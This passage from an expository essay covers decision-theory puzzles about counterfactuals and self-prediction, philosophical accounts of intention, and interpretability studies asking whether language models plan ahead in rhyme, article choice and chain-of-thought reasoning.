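However, he also proves that some simple agents need something like it. These agents go through a list of possible outcomes for each action and record the first one they can prove. If such an agent could prove that it won't take an action, it could prove that the action leads to anything at all, and would record the first outcome on the list. Benson-Tilsen shows that the agent is guaranteed to choose well only if every list starts with something at least as good as any possible outcome. The agent would then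 take any action it could rule out, because it would record that first outcome for it, as the chicken rule requires.

The rule of playing chicken doesn't help when the agent being evaluated doesn't follow it. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* describes a program that always outputs "Low", although "High" would earn more. One can prove that this program never outputs "Medium", and therefore that outputting "Medium" would earn it the top prize. A search for proofs may therefore pick "Medium" as the program's best option. The paper asks whether such a program, or a rock with "Low" written on it, is an agent at all.

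Avoiding spurious proofs isn't always enough to do well, either. In a game from the same paper, a human and a program each write down a number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets their number in dollars. Otherwise both get nothing. The human expects the program to predict him, so he writes 9. The program predicts this and writes 1, so the better predictor gets less money.

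### Doing without impossible suppositions

Two other proposals avoid asking what would happen if a program output something it can't output. According to the first, there is no fact about what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. While the agent is unsure what it will do, it can compare its options using statements with the "if" of elementary logic. Once it knows what it will do, any such statement about an option it rejects is trivially true. So someone who already knows what the agent will do can't use these statements to judge whether it chose well. Spurious proofs are still possible, so the agent would probably need something like the chicken rule.

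On the second proposal, if the agent had acted differently, it would have had different code and would have found that code when it looked. The spurious proof starts from the agent's actual code, so it doesn't establish what would have happened if the agent had taken $10. But the agent then has to imagine a past in which its programmers wrote different code. This resembles the argument that if a man had demanded money from Ada, she would have had to be a more timid woman. The most likely world with the other code might also differ from ours in irrelevant ways. If that world were luckier, the agent might choose a worse action just because its counterpart there would.

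Scott Garrabrant conjectured, roughly, that genuine counterfactuals have much shorter proofs than rival statements, which would give us a way to tell them from spurious ones. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes a world in which action 1 pays 10 if ordinary arithmetic is consistent and 0 if it isn't, while action 2 pays 5. The agent takes action 1 only if it can prove in arithmetic that doing so would pay 10.

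Mathematicians are confident that arithmetic is consistent, so intuitively action 1 would pay 10. But if the agent took action 1, it would have found a proof that this pays 10. Arithmetic could then prove both that the agent takes action 1 and that arithmetic is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which *Math for AI safety* (2026) presents as a special case of Löb's theorem, only an inconsistent system can prove its own consistency. Arithmetic can therefore prove that if the agent takes action 1, it gets 0. If arithmetic is consistent, it cannot prove that action 1 would pay 10, so the proof-length test picks the wrong statement.

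### Why would you do it?

People can't read their own source code, but they face a similar problem when they consider doing something they have every reason not to do. In *Why would you do that?*, Wolfgang Schwarz asks what we should suppose about their motives in such cases. For example, someone afraid of heights decides to stay away from the edge of a cliff. What would have happened if they had gone there?

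If you had gone to the edge, perhaps you would have had different motives and not been afraid. But then going might look better than staying away, and decision theory would wrongly imply that you should have gone. Similarly, Professor Procrastinate turns down an invitation to write a review because he knows he would never finish it. If we suppose that he would have accepted only if he had been more dutiful, we will conclude that he should have accepted.

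Alternatively, your motives would have been the same, and a glitch in your brain would have sent you to the edge. But then you would probably have turned round at once and gone to see a doctor, which isn't what you want to know when you wonder whether to go.

The remedies for artificial agents run into both problems. If an agent would go right only if a cosmic ray hit it, it has to imagine a glitch to consider going right. If going right would instead mean that it had different code, it may have to imagine having different motives.

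A commenter suggested that when we imagine the other choice, we should keep your beliefs and desires the same but suppose that you act on some reason you already have, even if it isn't your strongest, and that this reason keeps you going. You might walk to the edge for the view and be afraid the whole time. Schwarz replied that you may have no reason at all to go. What would you then say if someone asked why you were going, and why wouldn't your own behaviour trouble you?

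This objection matters less for many everyday decisions, because people usually have some reason for each option they take seriously. Ada would have had reasons both to pay and to call. Even when one option is plainly worse, people still seem able to compare them. Demski and Garrabrant say that someone asked to imagine taking the $5 might think "I'd have to be blind!", but would still see that it was the worse option and take the $10. They conclude that people do something we don't yet understand when they make decisions.

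### Intentions as self-fulfilling beliefs

The agent in the five-and-ten problem takes $5 because it has proved that it will. In *Practical Reflection* (1989), the philosopher David Velleman argues that our beliefs about what we will do normally help to cause our actions. He thinks that people want to know what they are doing and to understand it. If Ada believes that she is about to call the police, calling will satisfy this wish, whereas doing something else would leave her puzzled by her own behaviour. So the belief gives her a further motive to call.

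On Velleman's view, an intention is a belief that the agent recognises as self-fulfilling and forms because she wants it to come true. This could explain why deciding feels different from predicting. If Ada would call if she believed she would call, and pay if she believed she would pay, either belief would be correct, so she doesn't need prior evidence about which she will do. *Freedom Compulsion and Causation* also starts from the unusual relation people have to evidence about their own actions, and combines it with an interventionist account of causation to defend Hume's claim that we wrongly project the idea of compulsion onto regularities in the world.

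Someone who always did what she expected to do would be easy to manipulate. Demski and Garrabrant point out that if you act as predicted, a predictor can control you by choosing which prediction to tell you. Someone who always did the opposite couldn't be controlled this way, because no prediction would stay correct once she had heard it. Velleman's agents are harder to manipulate than someone who always does what she expects, because the wish to understand themselves is only one of their motives. If someone told Ada that she was about to burn down her shop, she would presumably reject the prediction rather than act on it.

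Several objections concern the link between intending and believing. Davidson describes a man who presses hard on his pen to make ten carbon copies but doubts that he is succeeding. He seems to intend to make ten copies without believing that he will. Velleman's defenders could say that the man intends only to try, but most people would not describe him that way.

Conversely, an insomniac may lie awake because she believes that she won't sleep. Her belief makes itself true, but she doesn't intend to stay awake. Velleman can exclude this case because the insomniac doesn't form her belief out of a desire for it to come true. But then it is largely the desire that distinguishes intentions from other beliefs.

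Critics also object that Velleman's account requires an ability to believe things at will. Before Ada decides, she has no more evidence that she will call than that she will pay, so something other than evidence must lead her to one belief. The toxin puzzle makes this objection more pressing, because if you could adopt any self-fulfilling belief about your own actions, it seems you could become a millionaire by adopting the belief that you will drink the toxin. Velleman could answer that this belief wouldn't be self-fulfilling, because the wish to act as you expected is too weak to make you drink something that will leave you ill for a day. You know this at midnight, so you can't form the belief.

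Ada would have had the conditional belief that she would call if a man demanded money. If Velleman is right, this belief could have helped make the counterfactual true by giving her a motive to call that she would otherwise have lacked. Such a belief isn't always enough to make the counterfactual true. Victor presumably believed that he would refuse any bribe, but his wish to act as he expected would not have been strong enough to make him refuse £20,000.

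## Plans inside artificial agents

Nobody can replace Ada's resolution overnight and leave the rest of her mind as it was, but a programmer can easily make this kind of change to some computer programs by finding the entry that records the program's plan, changing it and running the program again. Language models are harder to test because nobody wrote their plans for them, so researchers first have to establish whether they have plans.

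### Programs with stored intentions

Some early designers of artificial agents took Bratman's account of intentions as a guide. *BDI Agents* (Rao and Georgeff, 1995) describes the belief-desire-intention design, in which a program keeps separate records of its information about the world (beliefs), its objectives and their priorities (desires), and the course of action it has chosen (intentions). One such program, OASIS, managed air traffic, and its developers were testing it at Sydney airport in 1995.

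Rao and Georgeff argue that a program directing aircraft should store its choice as a third record, alongside its beliefs and desires, and reconsider it only when something important has changed. The program could instead work out the best action from its beliefs and desires whenever it had to act, but the wind may change while it is still calculating. If it starts again after every change, it may have no time left to direct any aircraft, and if it always carries out its first plan to the end, it may land them in the wrong order.

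A rough calculation shows the trade-off. Suppose that reconsidering takes a robot as long as one step, and that at each step there is a small probability *p* that its plan becomes pointless. If the robot reconsiders every *n* steps, it spends about 1/*n* of its time thinking. When a plan becomes pointless, the robot wastes about half of the *n* steps before it notices, so it wastes about *pn*/2 of its steps overall. Its total loss is therefore about

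1/*n* + *pn*/2

which is smallest when *n* = √(2/*p*). If plans fail once in 200 steps, the robot should reconsider about every 20 steps. If they fail once in 50 steps, it should do so about every 10.

Pollack and Ringuette (1990), in *Introducing the Tileworld*, built a simulation of a robot in a world that changes unpredictably. Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, used a simplified version. They varied how firmly the robot kept to its plan and measured how well it did. Their experiments showed that the robot can do better by screening out new options while it carries out a plan. Later experiments found that the size of this benefit depends on the environment.

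Rao and Georgeff also distinguish agents by what makes them give up a commitment. An open-minded agent gives one up when a change in its beliefs or desires calls for it, so in Ann's place it would order the second beer as soon as it wanted one. A single-minded agent responds only to changes in its beliefs. It would stop at one beer, but would drop its plan to read if it learned that the library had closed without lending it the book. A blindly committed agent rejects any belief or desire that conflicts with its commitments, so it would keep looking for the book.

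By the intervention test, the intentions of these programs are causes. If someone changed only the stored intention, from landing one aircraft first to landing another, the program would give the pilots different instructions. A stored intention could also have effects even if the program never carried it out. Suppose the program refused an aircraft the runway at noon because it intended to land a different flight then, and a storm later closed the airport at half past eleven. The flight never landed there, but the intention had already affected the aircraft that was refused.

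### What makes a system an agent

A system can behave usefully without having a plan, as when a rock happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes that an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. On this definition, the rock isn't an agent, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

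Their main example is a mouse on an icy strip of three squares. It starts in the middle and can go left or right. Let *p* be the probability that it moves the way it chose and doesn't slip the other way, and *q* the probability that some cheese is on the right. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)

With *p* = 0.75 and *q* = 0.9, this is 0.7, so the mouse should go right. If someone moved the cheese so that *q* was 0.1, this would fall to 0.3, and a mouse that had learned of the change would go left. The mouse would also go left if the cheese stayed put but the ice became so slippery that the mouse usually slid the wrong way.

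On this definition, whether the mouse is an agent when it goes right today depends partly on what it would have done if the cheese had been elsewhere. The case of Frankfurt's driver, coasting downhill with his hands off the wheel, also depended on what he would have done in other circumstances. But the definition only requires the mouse to be able to learn, not to have a conditional intention about the other square.

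Kenton and colleagues represent this ability with an arrow from the location of the cheese to the mouse's decision rule, in the kind of graph that MacDermott and colleagues later used for Newcomb's problem. The mouse changes its rule because of what it found on earlier trials, so each cause comes before its effect. The arrow may seem to run backwards in time because the mouse reaches the cheese only after deciding.

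A thermostat turns on a heater when a room gets cold. If someone rewired the heater to cool the room, the thermostat would still turn it on, so it isn't an agent under this definition. However, its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, as an agent.

They say the same about programs that learn by trial and error. The training process is an agent, but the policy it produces generally isn't, because the policy no longer adapts after training. Such a policy may specify an action for thousands of situations that never arise and still not be an agent by this definition. Language models are a less clear case. A model's internal settings also stay fixed after training, but it may act differently if a user tells it in the prompt that its actions now have different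 effects.

### Planning the next word

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In principle, it could choose each token without planning the rest of the sentence. Testing whether models do plan ahead became easier once researchers could identify and alter the internal activity associated with particular words.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) describes a 2025 study of Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku by Jack Lindsey and colleagues. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Lindsey's team found a representation of "rabbit" that was active before the model wrote the word. When they altered such representations, both the rhyming word and the words leading up to it changed.

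Many other studies had shown only that researchers could predict a model's later output from its internal activity. Hanna and Ameisen argue that this isn't enough to show planning. A model that always wrote 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on would need no plan, yet its later numbers would be easy to predict. They set two conditions for latent planning:

- The model has an internal representation of a later word or concept that causes it to produce that word or concept.
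- The same representation causes the model to write text beforehand that makes the later word fit.

A model completing the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin" may meet only the first condition. It may represent Austin as soon as it reads "Texas", and if a researcher removes that representation, it may fail to write "Austin". But it would probably still write "is".

To test both conditions, Hanna and Ameisen gave five Qwen-3 models, ranging from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, unfinished sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which naturally ends with "an accountant". English uses "an" only before vowel sounds, so the model has to take the noun into account before writing it. All five models did well when the right article was "a", but only the largest also got more than 80% of the "an" sentences right. The two smallest never wrote "an".

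Hanna and Ameisen then broke down the models' internal activity into "features", each of which tends to respond to one concept. In sentences like this one, they found features for "accountant" that were active before the model had written "an" or "accountant". When they switched these features off where a model had been right, it became less likely to write "an". When they made the features five times as strong where a model had been wrong, it became much more likely to write "an". Strengthening random features didn't help. The features made almost no difference in sentences that required "a", perhaps because the models write "a" by default.

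There are less interesting explanations of these results. The "accountant" features might directly favour the word "an", as "salt" brings "pepper" to mind. But strengthening these features had much less effect when Hanna and Ameisen held the model's other features fixed, so much of the influence must pass through intermediate steps. Or the model might treat "an accountant" as a single long word. This is less plausible for another of their tasks, where a model must continue "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there" with "is 1" rather than "are 1". The largest model planned in that task too, but a similar task with Spanish articles was less successful.

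Such a plan reaches only one word ahead, but it has an effect before the model carries it out, an autonomous effect in Kavka's terms. If someone had stopped the model just after "an", it would never have written "accountant", but its representation of "accountant" would still have helped cause the "an".

### Planning a rhyme

Hanna and Ameisen found much weaker evidence of planning over longer stretches. They had the Qwen-3 models complete 985 couplets, given the first line of each. The largest model produced a proper rhyme about 60% of the time. When they suppressed the features for the sound at the end of the first line and boosted those for another sound, the larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time. So the features helped cause the rhyme, as the first condition requires.

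The second condition requires the rest of the line to prepare for the rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen took the lines that models had written with the new sound boosted, removed the last word of each, and asked the models to finish them. Boosting the new sound had changed the wording of the lines, but with that sound still boosted, the models were no more likely to reach the new rhyme from these lines than from the ones they had originally written.

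The models seem to look up the rhyme when they need it. Partway through the second line, features associated with the approaching end of a line become active, and the models then retrieve the sound that ended the first line. This resembles McDaniel and Einstein's view of how a cue can bring an intention to mind.

Only a small minority of couplets suggested more planning. For example, a feature for "night" was sometimes active before the model wrote "in the night". When the researchers boosted such features while a model was continuing a children's story, the larger models sometimes built a suitable phrase around the feature's word, but this effect was sensitive to the strength of the boost.

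Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, asked where in the text a language model holds information about a coming rhyme. They tested 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with up to 70 billion parameters. They trained a probe, a simple statistical model, to predict the rhyming word from the language model's internal state at the line break, before the language model had written any of the second line. In the largest model of each family, the probe did clearly better at the line break than one token later. In ordinary prose, a probe predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequency.

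Next, Ma and Rui tested whether the models used this information. Suppose two first lines are identical except that one ends with "fright" and the other with "fear". The researchers ran a model on both, copied its internal state at one position from the "fear" run into the "fright" run, and checked whether the second line now rhymed with "fear". The table shows how often the rhyme changed when they copied the state at every layer of the model, either at the last word of the first line or at the line break.

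| Model | State copied at the last word | State copied at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma-3-27B relied on its state at the line break. Copying that state at a single layer changed the rhyme in up to 63% of its completions (95% confidence interval 48% to 78%). In the other models, the state at the line break was like the barometer's needle. It matched the coming rhyme because the last word of the first line influenced both, but changing it barely affected the rhyme.

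Ma and Rui traced most of the effect in Gemma-3-27B to five attention heads, components that carry information from one position in a text to another. Altering only what these five heads carried from the last word to the line break changed the rhyme 57% of the time, about 90% as often as replacing the whole state at the best layer.

Their experiment used only five pairs of prompts and one kind of task. It also measured only the rhyme, so it shows that something at the line break in Gemma-3-27B causes the later rhyming word, but not that it shapes the words in between to lead up to the rhyme. Ma and Rui also note that a state inserted from outside might affect the output even if the model doesn't normally use the state at that position.

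We can't learn much from either study about the largest current models. Hanna and Ameisen found that planning increased with size within one family, which suggests that larger models may plan further ahead. But size can't be the only factor, since Llama-3.1-70B is more than twice as large as Gemma-3-27B and didn't use the line break.

### Plans written in words

Many language models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. It often contains sentences that look like plans or decisions, such as "I'll go left". A reader might naturally assume that the model goes left because it wrote that sentence.

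*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption with the model gpt-oss-20b. The model had to find its way through a small grid, collect a key and open a door, and it wrote some reasoning before each move. The researchers interrupted the reasoning at many points and forced the model to choose a direction, which let them find the point after which its preferred direction no longer changed.

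On average, the model's preference changed six times before settling, typically about halfway through the reasoning. In 753 decisions, the researchers could identify where the model committed itself in writing. In all but one of these, the preference had settled before the written commitment, usually by hundreds of tokens.

It would be wrong to conclude that the text has no effect. In another test, Okcu and colleagues inserted a sentence into the reasoning asserting that the model's second choice was correct, then forced it to choose. The less strongly the model leaned towards the direction it eventually took, the more often it switched:

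| Probability of the direction it eventually took | Switched to the inserted choice |
|---|---|
| Below 70% | 100% |
| 70–85% | 92.5% |
| 85–95% | 90% |
| 95% or more | 62.5% |

A neutral sentence changed the choice in only 9.6% of cases. The researchers also paired the description of one situation with reasoning the model had written about another. The model then gave an average probability of 60–67% to the direction that matched the reasoning, and 13–17% to the direction it had originally chosen in the situation described.

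These results are compatible. Suppose a man decides to buy lentils and then writes "lentils" on a shopping list. Writing the word didn't cause his decision, because the decision came first. But if someone changes the word to "rice" before he reaches the shop, he may well come home with rice. Similarly, the model's later tokens depend on all the text so far, including any inserted sentence. When nobody interferes, the written commitment agrees with the model's existing preference and so leaves it unchanged.

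By the time the preference settled, the model had usually written half of its reasoning, and that text may have helped to produce the preference. The written commitment came too late to cause the preference to settle.

The 99.87% figure also needs some care. The "preferred direction" at a given point is what the model would have chosen if interrupted there, which is a disposition and not a record of a decision. The point at which it settles can be identified only in hindsight, as with the readiness potential in Libet's experiment. Any series of changes has a last one, so some settling point before the end was likely whatever the model was doing. The inserted sentences changed the model's immediate choice, but it might have changed back with more time to reason.

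Changing the model's internal activity had less effect than changing its text. Okcu and colleagues could predict how decided the model was from the activity at one place inside it. But pushing that activity towards a particular choice produced the choice in only 3.6% of cases, no more than a random push did. Replacing the whole internal state over the last twelve tokens worked in 20.8% of cases at best. They point out that the information could still play some part in the choice, since other kinds of edit might have worked better.

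### Sentences that steer the reasoning

Interrupting a model is a poor way to measure the effect of a plan. Suppose a model is working out how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. It writes that each of the five digits corresponds to four binary digits, which suggests 20. If it then adds "Let me check this by converting the number" and a researcher interrupts it at once, it will probably still answer 20. But if it continues, the plan may lead it to do the conversion and find that the answer is 19, because the first 6 is 0110 in binary and the leading zero doesn't count.

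Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, therefore let the model continue. For each sentence in its reasoning, they went back to the point just before it and had the model write the rest again 100 times. They kept the cases where the new sentence differed in meaning from the original, and compared the answers with those from 100 continuations of the original sentence. The importance of a sentence *S* is

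*D*(answers with a different sentence ‖ answers with *S*)

where *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 if the two sets of answers have the same distribution and grows as the distributions move apart.

By this measure, sentences that stated a plan or expressed doubt about an earlier step mattered most. When the researchers instead forced an answer immediately after each sentence, calculations mattered most. The results differ because a plan affects the answer by determining which calculations come next. If the model would have done a calculation anyway once it had its plan, the plan deserves much of the credit.

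This is good evidence that written plans can be causes. It also avoids an objection to inserting sentences, because the model wrote all the alternatives itself. However, the main experiment used only one model, DeepSeek R1-Distill Qwen-14B, and ten mathematics problems. The researchers chose these problems because the model solved them between 25% and 75% of the time. On problems that a model always gets right, no sentence could make much difference to the answer.

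### Reasoning after the answer

On easier questions, much of the reasoning may come after the model has effectively settled on an answer. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS 120B. They used probes and forced answers to find when each model's final answer became predictable. They also had another language model read the reasoning so far and report whether that reasoning had reached an answer.

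On a general-knowledge test, probes could often predict the final answer almost from the start, long before the reader could find it in the text. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning "performative". On difficult science questions, the probes started near chance and improved as the reasoning went on. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference between the probes' and the reader's rates of improvement was 0.417 on the general-knowledge test and 0.012 on the science questions. The contrast was smaller for GPT-OSS (0.435 and 0.227).

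Expressions of doubt and sudden realisations occurred almost only in responses where the probes also showed a large change of answer, which suggests that they aren't just for show. But Boppana and colleagues found no consistent evidence that the sentence expressing doubt came at the same moment as the change.

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, looked for the sentence after which a model's confidence in its answer rose most. They tested gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and gemma-4-26B-A4B-it on mathematics, logic and science problems, using only cases where reasoning had made a clear difference. A single sentence usually accounted for most of the rise in confidence. It came after 13–23% of the reasoning in the Gemma model and 43–68% in gpt-oss-20b. Its position depended more on the model family than on the difficulty of the problem, whereas Boppana and colleagues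 had emphasised difficulty.

Scalena and colleagues call the reasoning after this sentence "epiphenomenal", the philosophers' term for something that has causes but no effects. They tested this claim on gpt-oss-20b by changing numbers in its reasoning about competition mathematics. The model kept its answer in 61% of runs when they changed a fifth of the numbers up to the boundary and cut off everything after it, and in 95% when they changed a fifth of the numbers after the boundary and left the earlier reasoning intact.

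With half of the numbers changed, the figures were 27% and 72%. Changes after the boundary therefore altered the answer in 27% of runs, so by the intervention test the later reasoning can sometimes affect the answer. "Epiphenomenal" is too strong a word for it, although it is mostly redundant when nobody interferes.

In much of this later text, the model checks its work. A check that finds no mistake leaves the answer unchanged, just as Black's plan leaves Jones's action unchanged when Jones decides for himself. Cutting off the reasoning before such a check therefore makes no difference to the answer, even if the check would have caught a mistake had there been one. To find out whether checks do anything, researchers would have to put a mistake into the reasoning before the boundary, let the model continue, and see how often it recovered. Boppana and colleagues found that stopping the reasoning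 early saved up to 80% of the tokens on the easier test, with similar accuracy. This shows that checks are rarely needed on that test, but they may still correct mistakes when they are needed.

### What "causal" means in these experiments

In *Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents*, Jia (2026) studies agents whose plans, memories and constraints are written into their prompts. Jia asks whether an agent's action changes when the record that should decide it changes, and stays the same when something irrelevant changes. The agent chooses from six actions, including vetoing a proposal and recalling an earlier commitment.

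In the strictest test, Qwen2.5-32B chose correctly 99.8% of the time when the prompt included the decisive record and 3.7% of the time when only that record was missing. Two other models, gpt-5.4-mini and qwen3-max, chose correctly every time even when given only the decisive record. But when the prompt contained a decisive record from a different case, gpt-5.4-mini followed it 95.8% of the time and qwen3-max 53.3%.

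Jia uses "causal" to mean only that the experimenter changed the prompt and the action changed accordingly. It doesn't imply that the written record corresponds to any mechanism inside the model, to a psychological state, or to the reasoning that produced the action. In the test with only the decisive record, the record also contained the code for the correct action, so a model could succeed by copying it. This is closer to showing that a man will buy what is on his shopping list than to showing what he had decided to buy.

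The same distinction applies to the other experiments. Changing a written plan tests whether the text has an effect, while changing the features for "accountant" tests whether an internal state has one. A model could pass either test and fail the other, just as Ada could say she would call the police without intending to, or intend to call them without saying so.

### A trigger that never comes

None of these experiments involves giving a model a contingency plan and then ensuring that the contingency never arises. The "accountant" features come closest to showing that an internal plan has an effect before the model carries it out, but there the planned word is the expected output and the model normally writes it, whereas Ada didn't expect a man to demand money and no man did.

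Researchers could adapt the experiment in which people watched for eight words that never appeared. Two copies of an agent would answer a shop's letters. One would also have an instruction to alert the police if a letter demanded money, but none of the letters would do so. If this copy handled the letters differently from the other, for example by recording every sender's address, the unused instruction would have made a difference through forethought. A third copy could receive an equally long instruction about something unrelated, to test whether any extra text would have the same effect.

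To show that an internal plan made the difference, and not just the words in the prompt, the researchers would also have to find a representation of alerting the police and suppress it while leaving the instruction in place, as Hanna and Ameisen did with the "accountant" features. The result might vary between models and would have to be checked again on newer ones. A model might look up the instruction only when a letter mentioned money, just as the Qwen-3 models seemed to look up a rhyme only after writing most of the line. Such a model would treat the other letters normally.
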